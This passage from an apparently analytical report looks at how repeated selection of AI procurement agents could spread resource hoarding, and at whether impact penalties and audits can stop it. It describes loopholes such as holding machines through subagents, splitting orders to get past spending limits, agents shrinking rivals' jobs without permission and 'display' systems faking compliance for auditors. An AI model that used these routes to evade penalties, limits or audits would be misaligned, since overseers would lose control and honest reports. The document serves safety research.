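None of these studies measured acquisitiveness, but an assessor can calculate how fast it would spread under given assumptions. Suppose a firm keeps the 20% of its agents with the highest revenue and trains all their successors on those agents' transcripts. If revenue follows a bell curve, the agents it keeps earn an average of 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, a figure called the *selection intensity*.

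Now suppose that acquisitiveness and revenue have a correlation of 0.2. The agents that the firm keeps are then 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 standard deviations more acquisitive than average, which is the covariance term in the Price equation. Successors inherit only part of this difference. With a *heritability* of 0.3, they inherit 30% of it:

1.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.084 standard deviations per cycle

At that rate, average acquisitiveness rises by one standard deviation in about twelve cycles, or three years of quarterly retraining. If 5% of agents originally exceeded some worrying level of acquisitiveness, about 26% would exceed it after twelve cycles, assuming the spread among agents stayed the same.

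Small changes in the assumptions matter a lot:

| Change to the example | Movement per cycle, in standard deviations | Cycles to move one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 12 |
| Keep the top 5% | 0.124 | 8 |
| Keep the top half | 0.048 | 21 |
| Heritability of 0.1 | 0.028 | 36 |
| Correlation of 0.05 | 0.021 | 48 |
| Correlation of −0.2 | −0.084 | 12, downwards |

If each cycle lasted only five hours, revenue would be mostly noise and would probably correlate much less with acquisitiveness, although twelve cycles would take just two and a half days.

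The training horizon does not appear in the formula, but myopic training can still slow the growth in spare machines by making agents more alike. If the number of spare machines per agent has a standard deviation of 2, twelve cycles add two machines to the average, but they add only 0.2 if myopic training reduces the standard deviation to 0.2.

Acquisitiveness could also spread without the firm selecting for it or even measuring it. Similarly, Pilgrim and colleagues' market, which charged for tokens, produced wrong answers without rewarding them. Selection there favoured prompts such as "Silence is mandatory", and in eight of the ten runs every surviving agent descended from a single founder. Losing that much variety would eventually slow selection unless new variants kept appearing.

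### Checks and remedies

An assessor should first determine how long after an action its results can still affect which agents the firm keeps. If training rewards only results up to the end of an order, but managers rank agents by quarterly revenue, the effective horizon is at least a quarter.

The firm can then run its own unit test with the supplier account that costs $5 now and saves $10 on the next order. An agent trained on single orders should decline it. The assessor would train one group of agents normally and put a second group through several rounds of ranking and retraining. If only the second group learns to open the account, the outer loop caused the change. The test population should be about as large as the real one, since Krueger and colleagues found more failures in larger populations.

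The firm's records can supply the numbers for the worked example. With 400 independent agents, an estimated correlation of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.05, so it is clearly above zero. With 50 agents, the standard error is about 0.14, so a real correlation of 0.2 could easily go unnoticed.

The most direct remedy is to close all accounts and release all machines between orders, so that an agent can't benefit from what it acquired earlier. The firm would lose any savings from keeping those accounts and machines. It could instead choose agents by a supervisor's forecast of how useful their actions will be, as in MONA, but it would have to avoid checking those forecasts against revenue.

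Another option is to limit how far successors can drift. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a training constraint that stops sycophancy from rising above its level in the original model, but otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to the result of standard training. A firm could apply the same idea to resources held per order. It should compare each new generation with a fixed ancestor, not just the previous generation. If it compared only successive generations and allowed an increase of 0.1 standard deviations each time, the agents in the worked example would pass every check and still drift by a full standard deviation in twelve cycles.

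The correlation could also be zero or negative, because hoarding might not help agents earn more, or might put customers off. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) includes comments from ChatGPT users, some of whom noticed sycophancy, stopped chatting with the system and used it only for practical tasks. If enough users did this, sycophancy would lower revenue. But customers can react only to what they notice, and a procurement agent's customers are unlikely to see its idle machines.

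A firm can also change the correlation by penalizing holdings when it ranks agents. Suppose revenue has a standard deviation of $10,000 per agent, and spare machines have a standard deviation of 2. With a correlation of 0.2, each spare machine is associated with an average of 0.2 × 10,000 / 2 = $1,000 of extra revenue. Subtracting $1,000 per spare machine from each agent's score would bring the correlation between score and spare machines to zero, and a larger penalty would make it negative. But the penalty has to cover every kind of holding that helps agents earn more. If it covers machines but not supplier accounts, the firm will keep selecting agents that leave accounts open.

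## Testing impact penalties when other agents are already acquiring resources

A firm that subtracts $1,000 per spare machine when it ranks its agents changes which agents it copies. An impact penalty makes a similar subtraction from each agent's training reward, so agents have less reason to reserve spare machines. Deciding what to subtract is hard when rivals are also taking machines, because the supply shrinks whatever the agent does.

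### Reward, baseline and weight

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the change as the distance d between the current state of the world, s, and the baseline state, s′. With r for the task reward, the total reward at each step is:

r − λ × d(s; s′)

The penalty weight λ has to be high enough to stop an agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps, but low enough to let it break eggs for an omelette.

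Researchers have mostly used three baselines:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began work.
- The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues compared these baselines in grid worlds, simple games on a board of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The meal can't be undone, so an agent that compares the present with the starting state has a reason to take the sushi off the belt. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off a belt and break. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so under the inaction baseline the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. It therefore collects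 its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency* (2019). It removes the reason for offsetting, because the agent is penalized for the rescue only once. But it can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be switched off unless it disables its off switch within two steps. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so waiting looks almost as good as disabling it now. With the discount factor that Turner and colleagues used, 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 instead of 250. Their solution is a *rollout*, a forecast in which the agent does nothing further. The agent compares the final outcomes with and without its action.

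### What the penalty counts

*Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, counts lost options:

d = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher the faster the agent could get from s to x. The penalty counts only losses of reachability, not gains. If the agent pushes a box into a corner, it can no longer reach any state where the box is elsewhere, so the penalty is large.

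*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, counts gains as well. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and calculate how an action a would change its ability to achieve each one:

penalty = sum over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent trains on R − λ × penalty/scale, where the scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) terms.

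Some impact penalties count gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals, as well as losses, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. An agent that hides from its operators to avoid shutdown keeps its ability to achieve almost every goal, so a penalty that counts only losses would not penalize hiding. Counting gains also gives an agent an incentive not to amass power, as the review *Low impact agency* (2023) points out.

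Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds. The full version, with rollouts and the stepwise baseline, avoided every side effect. With the starting-state baseline, the agent blocked a pallet that was moving towards a person. With the inaction baseline, it put the rescued vase back on the belt. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled its off switch. With relative reachability, which they tested using the inaction baseline, the agent both put the vase back and disabled the switch.

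These results showed how much the baseline matters, but no other agents in those worlds were competing for resources. Some later work has also dropped AUP's penalty on gains, which is the part that matters most here. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes, so an agent would receive no penalty for gaining machines.

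### A pool that rivals are draining

Suppose a cloud provider has 100 machines. A procurement agent holds 10, rivals hold 40 and 50 are free. The rivals reserve five free machines every hour, so after ten hours none will be left. The agent can wait, reserve 20 machines now, reserve all 50 now, or file a complaint that freezes its rivals' accounts.

The penalty could measure either the number of free machines in the pool or the agent's *reach*, meaning the machines it holds plus the free ones it could still take. Reach is a rough stand-in for attainable utility, since an agent with more machines available can do better at most goals. At the start, the pool has 50 free machines and the agent's reach is 60. If the agent does nothing for ten hours, the pool falls to 0 free machines and the agent's reach falls to 10.

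The table shows the deviation after ten hours, counting gains and losses equally:

| Plan | Free machines left | Final reach | Starting state, free machines | Starting state, reach | Inaction, free machines | Inaction, reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Reserve 20 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Reserve all 50 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Freeze rivals | 50 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

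If an impact penalty measures changes in the number of free machines relative to the inaction baseline, the agent can reserve as many as it likes without penalty, because rivals would have taken them all anyway. A penalty on the agent's reach applies to every machine it gains.

The starting-state baseline creates a worse incentive. If the penalty measures reach, it is largest when the agent waits and zero when the agent reserves the whole pool, because taking everything keeps the agent's reach at its starting level. If the penalty measures the number of free machines, the agent can avoid it only by blocking its rivals.

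If the measure counted only losses, as relative reachability does, every entry in the two inaction columns would be zero, and the agent could even freeze its rivals' accounts without penalty.

### Keeping the machines

With rollouts, the stepwise baseline gives the same figures as the inaction baseline for a single decision in the first hour, but the two diverge afterwards. Suppose λ is 1, ignoring the scale, and each spare machine gives the agent 0.1 of reward per hour. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a one-time penalty of 1 for each machine, which the reward offsets in ten hours. Under the inaction baseline, once the pool is empty, the agent receives a penalty of 1 per machine every hour, so keeping the machines is never worthwhile.

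The stepwise baseline also penalizes giving machines back. If an agent with 30 machines releases 20, rivals will take them and the agent's reach will fall to 10. AUP counts that as a change of 20, the same as for reserving them. Keeping idle machines incurs no further penalty, so an agent whose reservations renew automatically could hoard them indefinitely.

Under the inaction baseline, releasing the machines ends the hourly charge. This is also offsetting, but here the firm wants it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) distinguish good from bad offsetting in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. In their example of good offsetting, an agent opens the front door to go shopping and should close it on the way out, because the wind may otherwise knock over a vase. They conclude that existing baselines either allow both kinds of offsetting or prevent both.

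Leaving out the rollouts would open another loophole. Suppose the agent reserves five machines every hour, and the penalty compares only its reach an hour later with and without that reservation. After the first hour, it holds 15 machines and 40 are free. If it had waited, it would hold 10 and 45 would be free. Its reach is 55 either way, so it incurs no penalty. After five hours, the pool is empty and the agent holds 35 machines, still without a penalty.

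The scaling in AUP also gives smaller penalties to agents that already have more resources. If rivals will take whatever an agent leaves, the penalty for acquiring ten more machines is λ × 10/10 = λ for an agent with 10 machines, but only λ × 10/50 = 0.2λ for an agent with 50. Growing from 10 machines to 60 incurs a penalty of 5λ in a single action, but a total of about 1.8λ if the agent adds one machine at a time. Turner and colleagues also suggest dividing by the penalty for some mild action, which should avoid this problem.

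All three baselines normally begin when the agent does, so a successor that inherits 30 machines incurs no penalty for those its predecessor acquired. To penalise growth across a lineage, a firm would have to measure each successor's holdings against what the founding agent started with.

### Adding up small impacts

Now suppose that a penalty works well enough to hold each agent to 0.1% of a pool. If the firm runs 1,000 agents, they may take all of it:

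1,000 × 0.1% = 100%

Doubling the penalty weight might halve what each agent takes, but the firm could then run 2,000 agents, because the penalty formula doesn't include the number of copies. Guaranteeing that the agents' combined impact never exceeds the sum of their individual impacts wouldn't help either, because their individual impacts already add up to the whole pool.

If the penalty is based on how many machines remain free, the agents' individual penalties may add up to less than the damage they do together. Suppose that 1,100 agents compete for a pool of machines that 1,000 could empty. Removing any one agent would leave the pool just as empty, so each has no effect relative to its own inaction baseline and receives no penalty, even though together they have taken every machine.

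Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose measuring an AI's impact by comparing the world with one in which nobody successfully switched the AI on. They warn in a closing section on known issues that a series of low-impact AIs could "end up having a large impact even if no specific AI does so". They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence or outputs of the others, but describe this as a patch, not a proof that nothing else can go wrong.

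An example earlier in their paper shows why the patch may not help with a shared pool. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs, Alice and Bob, each calculate one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at it. Each considers only the case where the other is switched off. The laser would then miss, so giving the right coordinate counts as low impact. But both are on, and together they deflect the asteroid.

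Armstrong and Levinstein want that large joint effect, but the same reasoning could lead agents to use up a shared pool of resources. Each agent would ignore the other 999 and judge its own 0.1% as if nobody else were taking anything. Indifference might stop agents from deliberately building on each other's work, but the pool can run out even if they don't. Armstrong and Levinstein also note that their laser design fails if the AIs can see that the other is active, and procurement agents can tell that others are active because they can see the pool shrinking.

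### Selection for a weaker penalty

The weight λ is a training setting, so it can vary between agents and pass to their successors. Suppose that x spare machines bring an agent 100x − 2.5x² dollars of extra revenue per cycle. The agent keeps reserving machines until the next one would add less than λ:

| Weight λ | Spare machines | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10 | $750 |
| $40 | 12 | $840 |
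| None | 20 | $1,000 |

The penalty affects what the agent learns, but nobody pays it in money, so the firm sees only the revenue. If the firm copied agents in proportion to this revenue, the $40 variant would grow 1.12 times as fast as the $50 one and rise from 1% to half the population in about 41 cycles. If every agent also earned $10,000 from ordinary work, this would take about 550 cycles. Selection would favour removing the penalty altogether, but not holding more than 20 spare machines, because any beyond that reduce revenue.

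Engineers could weaken the penalty much faster than this. Lindner and colleagues say that engineers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does what they want. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this could take an AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no safe setting in between. If each firm lowers the weight until its agents keep up with its rivals', the weights could keep falling across the industry. Automatic tuning would not necessarily help. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) relaxes the penalty after actions that cause no recorded harm, which could include each small reservation.

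There is some evidence that penalties have a drawback for deployers. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for one another, some of which harmed an absent team. Penalising that harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% among what the paper calls trap favours. But the share of favours that agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesting agents' success rate fell by the same amount. A deployer who ranked agents by that success rate would prefer the ones without the penalty.

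A firm could also choose a more lenient baseline without changing the penalty weight. Under the inaction baseline, an agent with a penalty on free machines can reserve all 50 without incurring it, while an agent with a penalty on reach is penalized for each machine. A firm could truthfully describe both agents as having the same penalty weight and baseline. An assessor should therefore ask what the penalty measures, whether it counts gains, and when the baseline starts.

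### Penalising the group

A joint baseline compares the pool with what it would be if none of the agents had acted. Under this baseline, the 1,100 agents competing for the pool would incur a penalty for emptying it. But the baseline has to exclude the actions of every firm's agents. If it excludes only one firm's agents, rivals still empty the pool in the baseline, and the deviation is still zero.

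Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, developed a joint penalty for robots that are harmless alone but harmful together. For example, one warehouse robot carrying a large shelf down a narrow corridor causes no trouble, but several can block the corridor for human workers. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty and divides it among the robots according to how much each could have reduced it, and the robots then make new plans. In a test with two real robots, harmful encounters fell from 40% to 10%.

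The monitor needs a model of the harm, and for a shared pool it would also need information about what every rival would have done. The robots also reduce harm only when doing so does not interfere with their own tasks. Spare machines help procurement agents with their tasks, so agents following the same rule would keep the machines.

In a large fleet, dividing the penalty can give each agent little reason to use fewer machines. Suppose the joint penalty equals the percentage of the pool in use and 1,000 agents each hold 0.1%. Each agent's share is then 0.1. Under Rustagi and Saisubramanian's formula, an agent that gave up all its machines would reduce its share only to 0.0998, because the formula adds the same large constant to every agent's blame before dividing the penalty.

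### Sharing a budget

A firm could give its agents a combined budget of, say, 30 machines and penalise them all when their total exceeds it, instead of estimating what would have happened without the agents. The firm would need an up-to-date count of the machines they hold and a rule for dividing the budget, or the agents will compete for shares of it. A hard quota enforced from outside the agents, like the procurement firm's spending limit, is a different safeguard.

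*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) shows how badly agents can share a fixed budget. In one setting, between 4 and 16 agents each ran jobs for a different researcher, using a shared computing budget too small for everyone. Teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5. A single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64% and 32%, respectively.

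Some agents shut down or shrank other agents' jobs without permission. GPT and Qwen agents did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A firm that copied agents from its highest-scoring teams might spread this behavior, even though the total budget never grew. Adding a leader to the Claude teams improved results at every team size, but the leader needs to know which jobs are most valuable.

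Groups of agents can also take less of a shared resource than is available. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents received the same record of available capacity and could complete up to eight jobs. With one model, Sol, they completed 6.00 on average. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving them all the same number lowered it to 5.12. A budget rule that gives identical agents identical instructions could waste capacity in the same way.

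### Penalising an agent's own power

In the pool example, combining a penalty on reach with the inaction baseline was the only option that penalized the agent for every machine it gained but not for waiting. This combination requires less information about the pool than a joint baseline does, but the firm still has to forecast what the agent could do with what it holds.

An agent might avoid such a penalty by letting something else hold the machines. Armstrong explores this problem in *Subagents and impact measures*. If an agent creates a second agent that reserves 50 machines, the first agent's own reach may not change. The same could happen if the firm's account holds the machines. To prevent this, the measure would have to include everything that an agent's subagents, successors and owner hold because of its actions.

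Measuring only an agent's own power can also miss what other people lose. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in random grid worlds that also contained a bystander. The bystander lost some control over its surroundings in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. In some cases, the bystander began behind a box that the assistant did not move. An inaction baseline would not penalise this, but Yang and colleagues counted it as a loss because they compared each assistant with one that acted at random and might have moved the box. A similar comparison would penalise an agent for leaving idle machines reserved, since a random agent would sometimes release them.

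They also trained an assistant to increase both the user's and the bystander's control, with equal weight on each. In the 106 worlds where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, this training increased the bystander's control in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But it significantly reduced the user's reward, and the assistant needed to know what actions the bystander could take. A deployer who cares only about the user would have a reason to put less weight on the bystander's control.

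*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding an agent for other agents' success as well as its own. In one example, which is close to hoarding, an agent takes a tool from a shed and carries it all day, although it needs the tool only briefly. If the agent cares about others waiting for the tool, it has a reason to return it. The method requires the agent to have beliefs about what the others want, and it assumes that they follow fixed policies. In the pool, a considerate agent might release machines that an acquisitive rival then keeps. The considerate agent would also earn less, so selection could remove it.

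Penalising concentrated power would not solve the summing problem either. Li and Dennis (2024) propose such a penalty in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, so that one agent's failure cannot ruin the whole team's results. But if 1,000 agents each hold 0.1% of a pool, no single agent has much power, and nothing is left for anyone else.

### How the baselines compare

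The table assumes that the penalty counts gains as well as losses, and that rivals will take any machine the agent leaves:

| Baseline | Penalty on free machines | Penalty on the agent's reach | When the agent no longer needs its machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent pays for its rivals' reservations, so it gains by blocking them | The agent pays for waiting and can reserve machines for free until its reach is back to its starting level | With a penalty on reach, it pays if releasing them takes its reach below the starting level |
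| Inaction | The agent reserves machines for free | The agent pays for its gain for as long as it keeps the machines | With a penalty on reach, releasing them ends the charge |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | The agent reserves machines for free | The agent pays once for each gain | With a penalty on reach, releasing them costs as much as reserving them did, and keeping them is free |
| Joint inaction, covering every firm | The agents pay for emptying the pool, but each bears a small share | The agents pay for their combined gain, but each bears a small share | Releasing them lowers the joint penalty only if other agents leave them free |

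## Testing what audits of single models can certify

An impact penalty with a good baseline still fails if its weight is too low, so a firm has to check how its trained agents behave. A goal audit is the most direct check because the auditor can look for hoarding itself.

### How auditors look for hidden goals

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an alignment audit as a systematic investigation of a model's tendencies, including sycophancy and hidden goals. Auditors chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity with interpretability tools. Nobody knows in advance what hidden flaws a real model might have, so researchers measure auditors' skill with *auditing games*, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is.

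In the best-known auditing game, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its developers did not intend, and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of four human teams found the objective. When Anthropic gave the same game to an AI agent, it won 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agent, so these figures may overstate its ability.

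Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each version with thirteen sets of tools and could submit ten guesses. Using ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although the two groups differed only in how the researchers had trained them.

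The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger auditors may do better. But none of the fourteen behaviours was a tendency to gain or keep resources. The most relevant was a hidden goal of getting users attached to the model, which could help keep a system in service. The investigator reliably found this goal because it showed up in ordinary conversation.

Developers can also train better auditors. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5 to audit targets with behaviours planted in their system prompts, where the procurement firm's hoarding also began. The trained model scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. In earlier attempts, the auditor had learned to invent alarming findings. Rosu and Wang had to include targets with nothing to find to keep false alarms rare.

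The most realistic of these tests was a blind audit at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher who had two hours to review the results identified all five models correctly, though none of the saboteurs had learned to hide. The automated auditor's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of transcripts hid clear evidence against the other two.

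### What a clean result covers

A clean audit shows that a model, in the configuration tested, behaved acceptably on the sampled tasks. Suppose a procurement agent fills 300 test orders without an acquisitive act, such as leaving open an account that the order didn't need. An agent that commits such an act on 1% of orders would complete 300 orders without one only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the agent's rate is below 1%, provided that the test orders resemble real ones and the auditor recognises acquisitive acts.

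A model may also fail in ways the auditor hasn't thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen. The limit stays valid however often the tester checks it, so the tester can stop as soon as it is low enough. The basic guarantee assumes a fixed distribution of tasks after release, though an extension allows for known differences between test tasks and real ones.

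The same model can behave quite differently from month to month. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tracked twenty kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The typical variation in a misbehaviour's rate while one model was in service was larger than the typical change between successive models. Changes to system prompts may explain some of this variation, which is a good reason not to apply results from one configuration to another.

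When an audit looks for hidden goals, how informative a clean result is depends on how often the audit finds such goals when they exist. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and the audit catches 58% of those models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model has a hidden goal from 10% to about 4.5%. If the audit catches only 22% of them, the chance falls to 8%.

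Auditors rarely know which of these figures applies. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests, offers no quantitative guarantees because it used ten models and one team of auditors, who could not repeat the game once they knew the answers. A method's success also depends on the behavior it is used to detect. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which covers audits of 163 models with planted biases, three methods that use a model's internals all helped uncover race bias, but one of them made age bias harder to find. An auditor's success at detecting flattery might therefore not carry over to detecting resource hoarding.

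### When every variant passes

Now suppose that auditors have tested two variants so thoroughly that they know the rates exactly. The first commits an acquisitive act on 0.1% of orders and the second on 0.9%. Both pass an audit with a ceiling of 1%. The firm also wants the average across its whole fleet to stay below 0.5%. If the second variant handles a share p of the orders, the average is:

0.1% + 0.8% × p

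The fleet's rate of acquisitive acts per order exceeds 0.5% once the second variant handles more than half of the orders. If the second variant starts at 1% and the ratio of its share to the first variant's grows by a factor of 1.048 per cycle, as in the earlier takeover example, it reaches half in about 99 cycles. In a fleet that fills 100,000 orders per cycle, acquisitive acts would rise from 108 to 500 per cycle. No agent's behaviour changes during that time, so repeating either audit would give the same result.

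*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) formally proves that selection can push a population's average rate past a certified limit while every agent's rate stays fixed.

If every variant's rate is below 1%, the average must be too, so a firm that can tolerate 1% doesn't need to track the mix of variants for this purpose. A stricter firm could lower the ceiling for each variant to 0.5%, which would rule out the second variant. To show that a variant meets the lower ceiling, an auditor would need about 600 clean orders instead of 300.

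But neither ceiling limits how many resources the fleet accumulates, because the rate doesn't measure how much each act acquires or how long the agent keeps it. Even if every agent belonged to the first variant, 100,000 orders would leave about 100 more accounts open each cycle, and the total would keep rising until somebody closed them.

### Rare acts

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even carefully supervised breeding of AI systems can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their "phenotype", or observable behaviour. This makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Williams and colleagues give a similar warning about a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it, but at the same failure rate, a fleet that fills 10 million orders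 a year would average about one such failure a year.

A behavior that occurs only once may still spread if other agents can inherit it. Suppose an agent discovers by accident that splitting an order in two gets around its spending limit, and saves the trick to shared memory. Every later agent could then use it routinely, although an auditor who tested the original agent would almost certainly have missed it.

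Auditors can search harder for a failure they already have in mind, but this can take a lot of computing power. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce four steps of the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. One AI agent set up scenarios to provoke each step in another agent. It provoked one step less often than the others, and that step took far more computing power to reproduce. An auditor who did not already know about that step might well have stopped before finding it.

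Using real past work as test material gives broader coverage. Williams and colleagues took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. On the categories that both methods covered, and for misbehaviours whose rates later changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. But it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a misbehaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and the actual figure was 35.2. The forecast was too low mainly because the test environment didn't match the real one. Similarly, a procurement agent might hoard when dealing with real suppliers even if it behaved well with simulated ones.

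An auditor who looks inside the model could find a disposition before it affects behaviour, which might avoid the problem that Müller and colleagues describe. But interpretability tools did worse overall in AuditBench than the best tools that relied only on prompting, and they cannot reveal a disposition stored outside the weights, such as a script that opens accounts.

### Repeated testing selects for passing

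Suppose the firm tests each prompt on 300 orders and rejects it if any order leads to an acquisitive act. A prompt that leads to such an act in 0.9% of orders has about a 7% chance of passing. If a manager rewords the prompt after each failure without changing that rate, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is about 50%. The manager may sincerely believe that the last rewording fixed the problem. Li and colleagues' guarantee would not prevent this, because it covers repeated checks on one system and each reworded prompt creates a new system.

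Selection can also produce variants that behave differently during tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, includes a case from Charles Ofria's work with Avida, a platform on which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Ofria wanted to study how these digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

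Copying speeds stayed level at first but then started to rise, because Ofria had used the same inputs in every test and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying. He then drew the test inputs at random from the distribution used in the normal environment. This helped, but speeds still rose, because some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could copy itself faster afterwards.

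Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking how fast the organisms in each lineage copied themselves in the normal environment and removing any that would have copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

Ofria's test removed the fast copiers in Avida that it could detect and left the ones it could not, though no organism intended to deceive anyone. The same could happen at a procurement firm if some prompts made agents behave more carefully with suppliers whose names looked invented.

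Current tests differ from real use in ways that selection could act on. When Williams and colleagues asked a language model to tell tests from real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but also 5.4% of real conversations. For simulated deployment, the rate was much closer to that for real conversations. A model that can spot a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, and AI developers run far fewer rounds of selection than Ofria did. But a firm that rewords and tests hundreds of prompts every week could catch up quickly.

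### When a penalty is too strong

Harsher penalties for failing an audit don't necessarily help. Lo and Zhao model this with four inherited types of AI:

- self-directed systems, which use all their resources to replicate;
- compliant systems, which give up 10% of their growth to help humans;
- "display" systems, which give up 15% to look compliant while remaining self-directed;
- "escape" systems, which give up 20% to replicate outside human control.

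Evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant systems 10% of the time. Any system they judge to be self-directed loses a share π of its copies as a penalty. Display and escape systems always avoid this penalty. A compliant system therefore grows by a factor proportional to 0.9 × (1 − 0.1π), a self-directed one by 1 − 0.9π, and a display system by 0.85 whatever the penalty.

| Penalty π | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Fastest-growing type |
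|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Compliance is the best strategy only if the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. Below that range, a self-directed system does better by accepting the occasional penalty. Above it, compliant systems lose so many copies to mistaken judgements that faking compliance becomes the better strategy.

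These limits follow from costs and an error rate that Lo and Zhao chose for illustration, not as forecasts. The result also assumes no shared failures and no extra rewards from humans, both of which matter in the rest of their model. It further assumes that display always works, which particularly favours faking.

A more accurate audit can remove the upper limit on the penalty. If evaluators make mistakes 5% of the time, compliance outgrows display and escape at every penalty up to the maximum of 1, and outgrows self-direction whenever the penalty exceeds about 0.11. But accuracy helps only if faking slows growth more than complying does. If display slowed growth by 10% or less, no penalty would make compliance the fastest-growing type. In Ofria's first test, where the inputs never changed, faking probably slowed growth very little.

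### How audits can favour restraint

Audits are useful because they can remove bad variants before anyone copies them, which keeps even profitable ones from spreading. The auditor in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment was more than 97% confident about each saboteur and would have tried hard to block its broad deployment.

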